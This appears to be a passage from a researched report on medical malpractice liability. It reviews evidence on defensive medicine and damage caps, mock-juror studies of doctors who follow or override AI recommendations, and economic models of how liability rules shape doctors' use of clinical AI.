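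Results from later Medicare data are less consistent. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Moghtaderi and colleagues (2019) found fewer stent and bypass procedures after states adopted caps, but more spending on imaging. Spending under Part B, which mainly covers doctors' services, rose, while hospital spending under Part A did not detectably change. Moghtaderi and colleagues were surprised by the increase and suggested that doctors who feel safer may tolerate more ambiguity about treatment, which can raise or lower spending. Across the literature, the evidence that caps reduce testing is mixed, even though doctors admit to ordering unnecessary tests more often than to any other form of defensive medicine.

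### Patients who cannot sue

Doctors can still be sued under a damages cap, so a cap can't show what would happen with no liability. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies a setting that comes close. During the study period, active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Their families and military retirees could sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and everyone could sue over treatment in civilian ones.

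Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, and so do soldiers and their families. Frakes and Gruber therefore compared the difference between on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients with the same difference for other patients. As an invented example, suppose that care costs $1,500 less on base than off base for active-duty patients, and $1,000 less for everyone else. The $1,000 reflects the general difference between the hospitals, so the remaining $500 estimates the effect of immunity. They also used base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients from places where they couldn't sue to places where they could.

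By both methods, inpatient care was about 5% lower when patients couldn't sue. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, adds that the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and that immunity reduced diagnostic testing by 22%. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, including in death rates and readmissions, but they did not treat that as settled. They call their evidence on spending "suggestive".

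The 5% figure may not hold for civilian medicine. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they have less to gain from ordering a test than doctors who earn a fee for it. Their active-duty patients are also healthier than average, and it isn't clear whether doctors practise more or less defensively with healthy people.

Testing fell clearly here, whereas damage caps have had mixed effects on it. One plausible reason is that immunity removes the lawsuit itself, along with the time and distress it involves, while a cap only reduces what the doctor's insurer might pay. Immunity is also easy to understand, whereas a civilian doctor may not know what her state's legislature has done. Partial protection can fail to change behaviour. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Waxman and colleagues (2014) found no effect on diagnostic services in three states that made negligence harder to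 prove against emergency doctors. Charges per visit fell in Georgia but not in Texas or South Carolina.

### When less liability means more procedures

Childbirth is a useful test because doctors can often choose between a vaginal delivery and a caesarean section. If doctors performed C-sections mainly to avoid lawsuits, a cap on damages should reduce them, but Currie and MacLeod argue that a cap could increase them. Fees for C-sections were roughly double those for vaginal deliveries, and a scheduled operation can save the doctor time. She may therefore have other reasons to operate in a borderline case, and the risk of being sued over a botched operation may deter her.

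In their model, more liability reduces the use of a procedure only if doctors make more harmful errors with it than without it. If the procedure is the safer option, more liability increases its use, so the same law can lead to more of one treatment and less of another.

Currie and MacLeod also studied reforms of joint and several liability. Under that rule, a patient can collect the full damages from any defendant who shares the blame, and usually collects from the one with the most money. The reforms allowed this only against a defendant who was at least 50% responsible. Currie and MacLeod argue that this change can make a doctor more careful, even though it looks like another limit on liability, because it ties what she pays more closely to what she did.

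Suppose a doctor bears 60% of the cost of her own errors and 40% of the cost of the hospital's. Extra care that prevents $1,000 of harm from her own errors then saves her $600. If a reform changes her shares to 90% and 10%, the same care saves her $900, even if her total bill stays the same. These percentages are invented, and Currie and MacLeod say that nobody can measure the real ones. The same reasoning applied in the contract example, where a law firm's willingness to check a draft depended on its share of the harm the check would prevent.

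They tested these predictions on US birth records from 1989 to 2001, using a 10% sample from states whose laws had changed. Caps on noneconomic damages increased C-sections by about 5% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 6%. Reform of joint and several liability reduced C-sections by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position. A general change in patients' health or in record-keeping would probably have affected both kinds of complication, so it is unlikely to explain the results. They found no effect on newborns' Apgar scores, a quick measure of a baby's condition at birth.

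The timing also supports them. A new cap usually doesn't apply to earlier cases, but when a court strikes a cap down, it can stop applying even to cases that began while it was in force. Doctors therefore have a reason to react before a cap is struck down but not before a new one takes effect, which matches the data.

However, their result for caps is fragile. It depends on estimating the effects of all the reforms together, which is hard because states often passed them as a package. Later researchers have mostly not reproduced it. Courtemanche and Garuccio list five causal studies that found no effect of caps on C-sections in their main sample or an important part of it. Two of the five found that caps reduced C-sections in lower-risk pregnancies, as the usual account of defensive medicine predicts. But Frakes and Gruber found in a second study of the military that immunity increased C-sections.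 Across all reforms and intensive birth procedures, the review lists ten reductions, ten increases and 30 results with no detectable effect.

The evidence on joint and several liability has held up better. Six results in the review show that reforming this rule improved outcomes for mothers or babies, three show no effect, and none shows harm. The studies are few and their data overlap, but they suggest that who pays for which error can matter more than how much defendants pay in total.

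### Turning patients away

Negative defensive medicine is harder to detect, because hospital records list the operations surgeons performed, not the ones they declined. The best indirect evidence concerns where doctors work. Pesko and colleagues (2017, described in Courtemanche and Garuccio) found that caps increased the number of doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in low-risk specialties. Matsa (2007) found no overall effect but an increase in rural areas. Other studies found no change in the number of doctors.

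These are effects on activity level, not on care. A state can have careful obstetricians but too few of them, and a study that covers only the patients doctors accepted will miss that shortage.

### Changing the standard instead of the damages

A damage cap limits the damages for falling below the standard of care but doesn't change the standard. Many states have also changed the standard itself, switching from the customs of doctors in the same area to a national standard. If doctors respond to what the law requires, those in areas with unusual practices should then have moved towards the national norm.

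*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) estimates that when states switched from local to national standards of care in malpractice law, the gap between state and national rates for various treatments and diagnostic procedures closed by 30% to 50%. If the national rate for a procedure was 20 per 1,000 people, a state that performed 30 would fall to between 25 and 27, and a state that performed 10 would rise to between 13 and 15. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) found the same convergence for surgery at the county level, with larger effects in rural counties.

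This is a much larger response than most studies of caps have found, and it helps to explain why those studies found such small effects. If the law requires only that doctors do what other doctors do, a doctor who follows custom is fairly safe whether the damages are $100,000 or $10 million. Raising the damages gives her no reason to do better than custom. Frakes and Jena make this argument in a working paper and warn against drawing general conclusions about liability from experience with caps.

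Convergence on the national rate may not improve care, since that rate may be too high or too low. But Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found signs that care improved where the new standard demanded more than local custom had. Injuries to mothers and preventable birth complications fell in areas that had started with lower-quality care. Where the new standard arguably allowed worse care than before, they found no decline in quality. Doctors who already exceeded the legal standard apparently continued to, which suggests that liability wasn't the reason they were careful.

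### Does liability make care safer?

Defenders of malpractice law can accept that it causes some wasteful tests if it also prevents injuries. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2020), the main review of whether it prevents injuries, found 37 studies. Some appear in more than one row of this table.

| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that more liability improved it | Some evidence, often limited |
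| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as surgical complications | 12 | 7 | 5 |

They concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Some of the results that did link the two are hard to believe. One study implied that doubling a county's malpractice awards per person would reduce deaths from all causes by 2%, although medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths.

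There are good reasons to expect a weak effect. Kessler cites research from New York in which only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Doctors who see careful and careless colleagues alike being sued will learn little from those claims. Mello and colleagues add that many errors are momentary lapses, which the threat of a lawsuit can't easily prevent.

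Sage and Underhill accept the review's conclusion but argue that its method may have biased it towards finding no effect. The review pools small legal changes, which many doctors never heard about, with large differences in claims and premiums. In addition, 21 of the 37 studies used measures of liability that included claims, their cost or the cost of insurance. Bad care increases all of these, which could hide any improvement in care that lawsuits produce.

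Scoring each study as for or against deterrence also loses information. The review counts the fall in birth complications after joint and several liability reform as evidence against deterrence, because the reform limits what defendants owe. Currie and MacLeod count the same result as evidence for deterrence, because the reform makes doctors answer for more of their own mistakes. The review also records Frakes and Jena's study as finding no deterrence, based on its results for tort reforms, although their finding about the change in the standard of care is more interesting.

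The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*. They compared hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in other states. They used Patient Safety Indicators, federal measures that count events such as accidental cuts during surgery from hospital records. Preventable events became more common after the caps.

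Mello and colleagues called an earlier version of this study an outlier. In 62 of the study's 93 statistical models of non-fatal events outside obstetrics, caps made care less safe. The chance that a patient suffered any of these events rose by 0.16 percentage points, or about one more event for every 625 patients. Most of the models of deaths detected no effect. The 62 models all rest on the same five states, so they don't confirm the result independently, and anything else that happened in those states at the time could distort many of them at once.

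Caps might also change who is in hospital. If doctors who fear lawsuits less stop admitting borderline patients, those who remain will be sicker on average and will suffer more adverse events, even if their care is just as good. This is plausible because Cotet (2012) found that caps reduced hospital admissions. Zabinski and Black also found a 7% rise in injuries to mothers in some vaginal deliveries. A change in admissions explains this result less convincingly, because women in labour go to hospital whatever the malpractice law is, although a cap could still affect which of them have C-sections.

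Courtemanche and Garuccio had the published version of the study and still conclude that caps do not generally harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members often face malpractice claims, funded their work. For care outside obstetrics, they count two causal results showing that caps improved outcomes, four showing no effect and two showing harm, which is a more even split than their conclusion suggests. One of the results showing harm is Zabinski and Black's, and the other is Cotet's finding of more deaths from medical and surgical complications.

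The evidence against a large effect of damages on deaths is stronger than the evidence against a small effect on non-fatal injuries. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Zabinski and Black's work notes that nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability makes drivers more careful have also produced mixed results.

### How far this applies to AI

Doctors who use AI have the same insurance as other doctors and dislike lawsuits for the same reasons. A law or contract that moves the damages to an AI vendor, but still allows the doctor to be sued alongside it, may therefore change the doctor's behaviour less than the size of the damages would suggest. The research is much less informative about vendors, because a software company has no entry in the federal database and may care a great deal about the size of an award.

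Evidence that liability increases testing is a poor guide to whether it would increase checking of AI output. Health insurers pay for an extra scan, and a doctor or hospital may profit from it, but usually nobody pays a doctor to spend ten more minutes checking whether an AI system has misread the scan she already has. If she wants protection from liability, she may find it easier to order another test, or to avoid the AI altogether, than to check its output carefully. Hospitals that pay doctors a salary would weaken the incentive to order the test, but that would not give doctors time to check the AI's output.

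A bigger difference is the lack of a settled standard of care. Frakes could measure doctors moving towards national practice because a national practice existed. For a new AI tool, there may be no agreement on whether a careful doctor checks every output, a sample or only the surprising ones. His results suggest that a clear rule could change behaviour more than higher damages would, but also that doctors would follow a bad rule. The areas that improved in Frakes and Jena's study were catching up with methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas a medical board writing detailed rules for a new AI tool might be guessing.

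The choice of whom to hold liable may matter more for AI than for ordinary malpractice. Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, favour placing more of the liability on hospitals, which can redesign care and whose insurance costs depend more on their own record. Liability can do little about a nurse who overlooks an alert at four in the morning, but managers decide months in advance whether to set the alarm at 25% and whether to drop the manual screen at the start of each shift, so they have time to consider what a mistake would cost.

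## Do jurors blame professionals more for following AI or for overriding it?

In an American malpractice trial, a jury usually hears medical experts from both sides and decides whether the doctor met the standard of care. If doctors haven't yet agreed on how to use an AI tool carefully, jurors must decide for themselves whether it was reasonable to follow or override its advice. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen predicted that the law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because doctors who give the customary treatment are usually safe from liability. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that prediction on potential jurors.

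### Four models of blame

The prediction depends partly on how jurors judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. Tobia and colleagues compared four models of that judgment. This table gives the doctor's safest choice under each.

| Model | If the AI recommends standard care | If the AI recommends something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow AI | Accept | Accept |
| Follow standard care | Accept | Reject |
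| Follow both | Accept | Neither is clearly safer |
| Discretion | Neither is safer | Neither is safer |

To test which model fits, they recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. In all four versions, the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning less blame. The results fitted the follow-both model best.

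In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a malpractice case. The article appeared in September 2026, but its data are from 2023 and 2024 and may not reflect how people see AI now.

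The table groups the average ratings by what the doctor did.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
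| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article's text has 60.07 where the table has 6.07. That is impossible on a seven-point scale, and the confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

In the 2023 US sample, following the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the doctor could not do both, and US adults rated her slightly lower for giving the standard dose (5.03) than for following the AI (5.16). If Price, Gerke and Cohen were right about jurors, her rating should have been much higher when she gave the standard dose.

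A gap that small could be chance, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore tested whether any true gap was smaller than a limit set in advance. Accepting and rejecting non-standard advice passed this equivalence test in all three groups. But the limit was generous. At half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for US adults, it was larger than the 0.71-point gap between doctors who accepted standard advice and those who rejected it. The intervals are more informative. For US adults, the advantage of accepting non-standard advice was probably between −0.1 and 0.36 points, so neither choice is much safer. For German physicians, the range was −0.12 to 0.67, so a real preference for following the AI is possible.

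Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the follow-both model also fits German physicians, but the follow-AI model fits them at least as well. The physicians rated doctors who accepted the AI's advice almost identically whichever dose it recommended, and the analysis detected no overall effect of giving the standard dose. The experiment included only 248 physicians, so it could easily have missed such an effect. German adults, by contrast, gave more weight to standard care than to the AI.

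The US replication found the same pattern as the 2020 study but a smaller effect. The advantage of following the AI was 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Both studies also excluded many participants who failed comprehension or attention checks. In the 2020 study, this left 401 people in the largest group and 284 in the smallest, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable, although Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they included everyone.

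It is also unclear how a half-point difference would affect a verdict. In 2023, every group's average was above the midpoint of 4, even for a doctor who gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice. A juror whose rating drops from 5.4 to 5.0 may still find for the doctor.

### Missed bleeds and missed cancers

In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked mock jurors to judge radiologists who had been sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that more than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over missed lung cancer. Some participants heard nothing about AI. Others learned that an AI system had also found nothing, or that it had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. Some of those who heard about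 AI also learned how often it makes mistakes.

In the case of the brain bleed, the results included the following.

| What the mock jurors knew | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often it does so | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Compared with using no AI, using an AI that agreed with him reduced adverse judgments by about 6 percentage points, while using one that disagreed increased them by about 17. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged the cancer, according to Bettelheim.

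Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and assume it is always right. Mock jurors who learned its error rate were indeed more forgiving of radiologists who had overridden it. An error rate can be a strong defence when the condition is rare, because many flags are then false alarms. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 72 normal scans. It catches 90% of the bleeds, but 80% of its flags are wrong. A juror who hears only the first figure may think the radiologist was reckless to ignore the AI, but hearing the second as well can help the juror see that careful radiologists override flags all the time.

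The idea that people see AI as magic can explain only part of the effect of disclosing error rates. Disclosure also helped the radiologist when both he and the AI had missed the bleed, cutting the share of jurors who sided with the patient from 50% to a third. If jurors had thought the AI infallible, learning about its mistakes should have made its agreement with him less reassuring. Perhaps they took a low error rate as a sign that a bleed the AI missed was hard to see. Whether the AI caught the bleed or missed it, the defence needs reliable figures and a judge who lets the jury hear them. The American Medical Association wants laws that would make AI companies disclose performance data. Such laws could help doctors in court even if they left the liability rules unchanged.

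### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty by working differently. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in Nature Health in March 2026, describes in its abstract an experiment with 282 people. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots but can make bleeding worse, the doctors need to know whether the brain is already bleeding. The AI correctly flags a bleed on the scan, but the radiologist sees none. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

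In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it without the AI and then again with it, and missed the bleed both times. Among the mock jurors, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient when told of a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when told of a double reading. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the double-reading share was close to the share when no AI was involved. The second reading therefore removed roughly all of the extra blame for overriding the AI.

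The experiment doesn't show why. Reading the scan twice gave the radiologist a second look and let him form his own opinion before the AI could influence it. Either could have impressed the mock jurors. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation is odd because this radiologist contradicted the AI, and a simpler one is that the single reading looked careless. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

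Double reading takes time, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that time against the lower risk of liability. A rough calculation suggests that the saving per scan may be small. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* puts the average radiology malpractice payment between 2010 and 2025 at $344,197. At that cost, reducing the chance of losing by 21.8 percentage points is worth about $75,000 per case. At an invented rate of one such case per 20,000 scans, the second reading saves $3.75 per scan. It would have to be very quick to pay for itself through lower liability alone. Double reading is easier to justify if it also catches bleeds, but this experiment can't measure that because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

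Mock jurors gave the radiologist credit for a second reading that had found nothing. In De Chiara and colleagues' model of the lawyer, documented checks similarly moved the loss to someone else without necessarily preventing it. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect itself and let the extra reading shrink to a few seconds. Jurors would need to know how carefully the radiologist looked, which they can't learn from a record that he read the scan twice.

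### The safest choice for a radiologist

Suppose the AI flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist. If he overrides the flag and is wrong, he has a high chance of losing a lawsuit. If he accepts it and orders another scan, he is very unlikely to miss a bleed, and a false alarm does him little harm. The patient goes through the extra test and the worry, and an insurer usually pays for the test. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Bernstein calls the likely result defensive medicine. A radiologist who thinks only about liability should therefore agree with the AI when it finds something, even if he is fairly sure it is wrong.

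Avoiding AI altogether would keep it from creating evidence against him, but the percentages from the brain bleed experiment suggest he could lose more cases that way. Suppose he would miss 100 bleeds when working alone, every missed bleed leads to a trial, and AI would correctly flag 70 of them. Without AI, he loses 56 cases. With AI, he loses 15 of the 30 cases in which the AI also missed the bleed, plus 72.9% of those in which he overrode a correct flag. If he overrides half of the 70 flags, he loses about 41 cases. He would have to override more than about 80% of them to do worse with AI than without it. He is more likely to lose at trial if he missed a bleed that AI had flagged, but AI also prevents many of the mistakes that patients could sue over. This calculation leaves out scans that he would have read correctly alone but gets wrong because the AI misleads him, which Bernstein's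 group has also observed.

His liability would be lower still if he could use the AI without leaving a record of the flags he overrode. Jurors would then treat those 35 missed bleeds as ordinary mistakes, and he would lose about 35 cases instead of 41. He would want to keep the AI's output whenever it agreed with him, because its agreement helps his defence a little, but deleting records selectively after a patient complains could get him into serious trouble with a court. A hospital can get much the same protection in advance by choosing a system that doesn't store its results, though this would make it harder for the hospital to learn from its mistakes.

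*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small study, examined how radiologists read chest X-rays when AI results stay in the patient's file and when they don't. The radiologists knew nobody could sue them over their answers, so the study can't show how they would behave with a real record.

A doctor can also have a diagnostic aid available and not consult it. Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, found that people did not rate a physician as less competent for failing to consult an available aid, even when they learned that the aid was more accurate than the physician. They did give low ratings to a physician who consulted the aid and ignored its advice. Among physicians who did not consult it, one who distrusted the aid got lower ratings than one who thought he already knew what it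 would recommend. So a doctor who never consults the aid can be rated higher than one who considers its advice and rejects it, although the second doctor has done more to check her own judgement.

That protection may not last if AI becomes routine. Tobia and colleagues found that people's views of what most physicians would do followed the same pattern as their views of what was reasonable. They expect the legal advantage of accepting AI advice to grow as more doctors use it. Jurors might then also start to blame doctors for not consulting AI, so avoiding a record would no longer protect them.

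### From mock jurors to real claims

Most of these participants read a short written case and answered alone. Real jurors spend days listening to opposing experts, one of whom can explain why a careful radiologist might reject an AI flag. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) came closer to a trial in an older study, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, which sent a national sample of US adults a DVD of a malpractice trial over possible appendicitis. The verdicts depended on whether the physician's decision fitted the patient's symptoms, and using a decision aid made no difference. But jurors who found him liable wanted to punish him more if he had gone against the aid than if he had followed it. The aid was much simpler than modern AI, but the result suggests that jurors may rely less on a machine's recommendation when they have good medical evidence.

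Earlier written experiments also found a weaker penalty for overriding. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006) found that heeding a computer aid reduced blame, while defying it led to about as much blame as not using one. In the radiology studies, overriding AI led to clearly more blame than not having it. This may be because people trust AI more than they trusted older aids, but the studies' cases and questions differed too much to be sure. The evidence that following advice reduces blame is more consistent than the evidence that overriding it adds blame.

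Participants did not deliberate, and discussion could make these effects larger. Suppose 12 jurors form their first opinions independently, using the figures from the double-reading study. If each has a 75% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will do so 95% of the time. If each has a 53% chance, at least seven will do so 47% of the time. If juries always followed their initial majority, a difference of 22 percentage points between individuals would become a difference of 48 points between juries. Discussion could also shrink the difference, for example if one juror understood false alarms and explained them to the rest.

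Jurors in the experiments see only the overrides that went wrong, as they do in real courts. A radiologist who correctly ignores 50 false alarms spares 50 patients an unnecessary test, but none of them sues, so no jury hears about it. Jurors' judgements can therefore encourage too much deference to AI, even if each verdict seems fair on its own facts. Hindsight may add to this, because in the chemotherapy cases only a doctor who rejected the AI's advice had visibly passed up an alternative that might have spared the patient harm.

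Few malpractice claims reach a jury, and most settle privately. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' views still matter, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. An insurer that expects to lose 73% of trials over overridden flags should offer more than one that expects to lose 56%, but only if the patient's lawyer finds out about the flag. A real lawsuit may also name the hospital and the AI vendor, while these experiments asked about one doctor at a time. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of mock jurors put some of the blame on the AI, but they often shifted it to the user or the victim once they learned that software can't be liable.

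These experiments don't show whether a hospital should buy an AI system, because the chemotherapy experiments compared only doctors who had one, and participants in the radiology experiments were asked only about the radiologist. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science reports that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, and to consider legal action, when an error involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. They reacted less harshly if physicians had worked actively with the AI. A hospital therefore has its own reason to want doctors visibly involved in decisions, even where a doctor would be safer accepting the AI's recommendation.

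## Does liability keep doctors from using AI, or change how they use it?

The mock jurors judged doctors who had already seen an AI system's advice. But a doctor who expects that advice to count against her in court can avoid the AI, or use it only when its answer is unlikely to cause her trouble. Dai and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence on Call* models that decision.

In the model, a doctor chooses between a standard treatment and a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. Only one is right for the patient. The doctor examines the patient and estimates the chance that the standard treatment is right. She can then ask an AI system, whose accuracy she knows, to recommend one of the two. She cares about the patient's health, but also about her own liability and income. She may earn more from the nonstandard treatment, and an insurer may pay her for using AI. Using AI also has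 a downside for the patient, such as a charge or a loss of privacy.

Dai and Singh compare the current liability rule with one that some lawyers and AI researchers expect to replace it. The table shows whether the doctor is liable if the treatment harms the patient.

| AI recommends | Doctor gives | Prevailing rule | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
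| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

Under the prevailing rule, the AI's advice doesn't change the standard of care, but either side can use it as evidence. A patient harmed by the nonstandard treatment finds it easier to sue if the AI advised against it, and harder if the AI recommended it. The proposed rule makes the AI's advice the standard of care, but only for a doctor who consults it. (The mock jurors gave weight to both custom and the AI, so they fitted neither rule exactly.)

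### Avoiding good advice and using AI as cover

In this invented example, the right treatment is worth $10,000 more to the patient than the wrong one, the AI is right 80% of the time, and using it costs the patient $100. If the nonstandard treatment causes harm, the doctor's expected liability is $4,000, or $3,000 if the AI recommended that treatment. She earns nothing extra from using the AI or choosing the nonstandard treatment, and she values a dollar to the patient as much as a dollar of her own.

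Suppose a doctor sees a patient for whom the standard treatment has a 75% chance of being right. Following the AI would raise the chance of the right treatment to 80%, which is worth $500, or $400 after the cost of using the AI. But the AI would wrongly recommend the nonstandard treatment in 15% of such cases, so following it would add $450 (15% of $3,000) to the doctor's expected liability. Because that exceeds the $400 benefit, she gives the standard treatment without consulting the AI, and the patient loses the benefit.

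Liability can also make the doctor use AI when she shouldn't. Suppose the standard treatment has only an 18% chance of being right for another patient. The best choice is to give the nonstandard treatment, which is right 82% of the time, without consulting the AI, but her expected liability would then be $720. If she follows the AI, her expected liability falls to $108, because she is liable only when the AI shares her mistake. She therefore consults it and follows its recommendation, which leaves the patient $300 worse off. Of that, $200 comes from more frequent errors and $100 is the cost of using the AI.

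The next table gives the range of cases in which she uses the AI.

| | Chance that the standard treatment is right |
| --- | --- |
| Best for patients | 21% to 79% |
| Prevailing rule | 15.7% to 74.5% |
| Proposed rule | 15% to 79% |

The proposed rule works better here because it ends the harmful avoidance and adds only a little unnecessary use. Dai and Singh find that neither rule is always better, partly because a doctor who earns more from the nonstandard treatment may avoid an AI that could advise against it. Their model doesn't include doctors checking the AI's reasoning, so it can't show how either rule would affect that checking.

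### Payment for using AI

Suppose an insurer pays the doctor $130 each time she uses the AI, and the nonstandard treatment earns her an extra $4,000. Under the prevailing rule, she uses the AI if the standard treatment has less than a 5% chance of being right, avoids it between 5% and about 25%, and uses it above that. So she uses it when she is almost certain of the answer and avoids it in some cases where she is less sure.

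When the nonstandard treatment has a 4% chance of being wrong, the doctor will give it whatever the AI recommends. She still uses the AI because the fee exceeds the patient's cost by $30. But if the treatment turns out to be wrong, the AI's advice becomes evidence. In those cases, the AI will have recommended against the treatment 80% of the time, adding $1,000 to her liability, and recommended it 20% of the time, subtracting $1,000. That adds $600 on average, or $24 per patient treated, which is less than the $30. At a 10% chance of being wrong, the added liability is $60 per patient, so she doesn't use the AI.

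If the AI becomes 90% accurate, it contradicts her mistakes more often. The added exposure at 4% rises from $24 to $32, and she stops using it for that patient. The paper's most surprising result is that a doctor can become less willing to use AI on some patients as it gets more accurate. But she would have ignored the advice anyway, so skipping the AI only saves the patient $100, and Dai and Singh acknowledge that such avoidance may be better for patients. In this example, greater accuracy also narrows the range in which she avoids the AI, from 5–25% to about 4–13%.

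The patients who lose out have a 21% to 25% chance of needing the standard treatment. They would benefit if the doctor followed an 80% accurate AI. Hiding the AI's advice from courts wouldn't help them, because the doctor would then run the AI on every patient to collect the fee, but still give these patients the more lucrative treatment whatever the AI recommended.

Insurers could instead pay for AI only when the doctor follows its advice. Dai and Singh find that an insurer acting for patients prefers this rule because it reduces pointless use. If the doctor ignores the advice, she still receives the fee but the patient pays it, so the rule works only to the extent that she cares about the patient's bill. The rule also gives her a reason to accept advice she doubts.

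### Liability for unequal accuracy

In the work discussed so far, the AI's accuracy does not depend on the liability rule. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, let the vendor choose how accurate to make the AI for different patients. They study a 2024 US federal regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Under this regulation, health care providers that receive federal funds may not use decision-support tools in ways that discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The regulation most obviously applies to hospitals and doctors, and an AI vendor has these duties only if the regulation covers it too.

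According to Luan and colleagues, the regulation was still in force in October 2026. But a 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally). Providers still have the duty, but they probably face less risk of federal action over a tool that works worse for some groups.

In the model, a vendor earns a fee each time a doctor uses its AI on a patient, who belongs to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Making the AI accurate costs more for the disadvantaged group, for example because there is less data on its members. If the AI is less accurate for that group, the doctor is liable whenever she follows a wrong recommendation for one of its members. More liability makes her less willing to use the AI on these patients. But the vendor loses fees when she stops using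 it, so more liability also gives the vendor a reason to make the AI more accurate for them.

This example applies the paper's formulas to invented costs. The disadvantaged group is half the size of the other, and accuracy costs 20% more to achieve for it. Liability is a percentage of what the right treatment is worth to the patient.

| Liability per error | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | AI use, advantaged | AI use, disadvantaged |
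| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98% | 70% | 94% | 38% |
| 25% | 98% | 75% | 94% | 35.5% |
| 33% | 98% | 77% | 94% | 35.8% |
| 34% or more | 83% | 83% | 63% | 63% |

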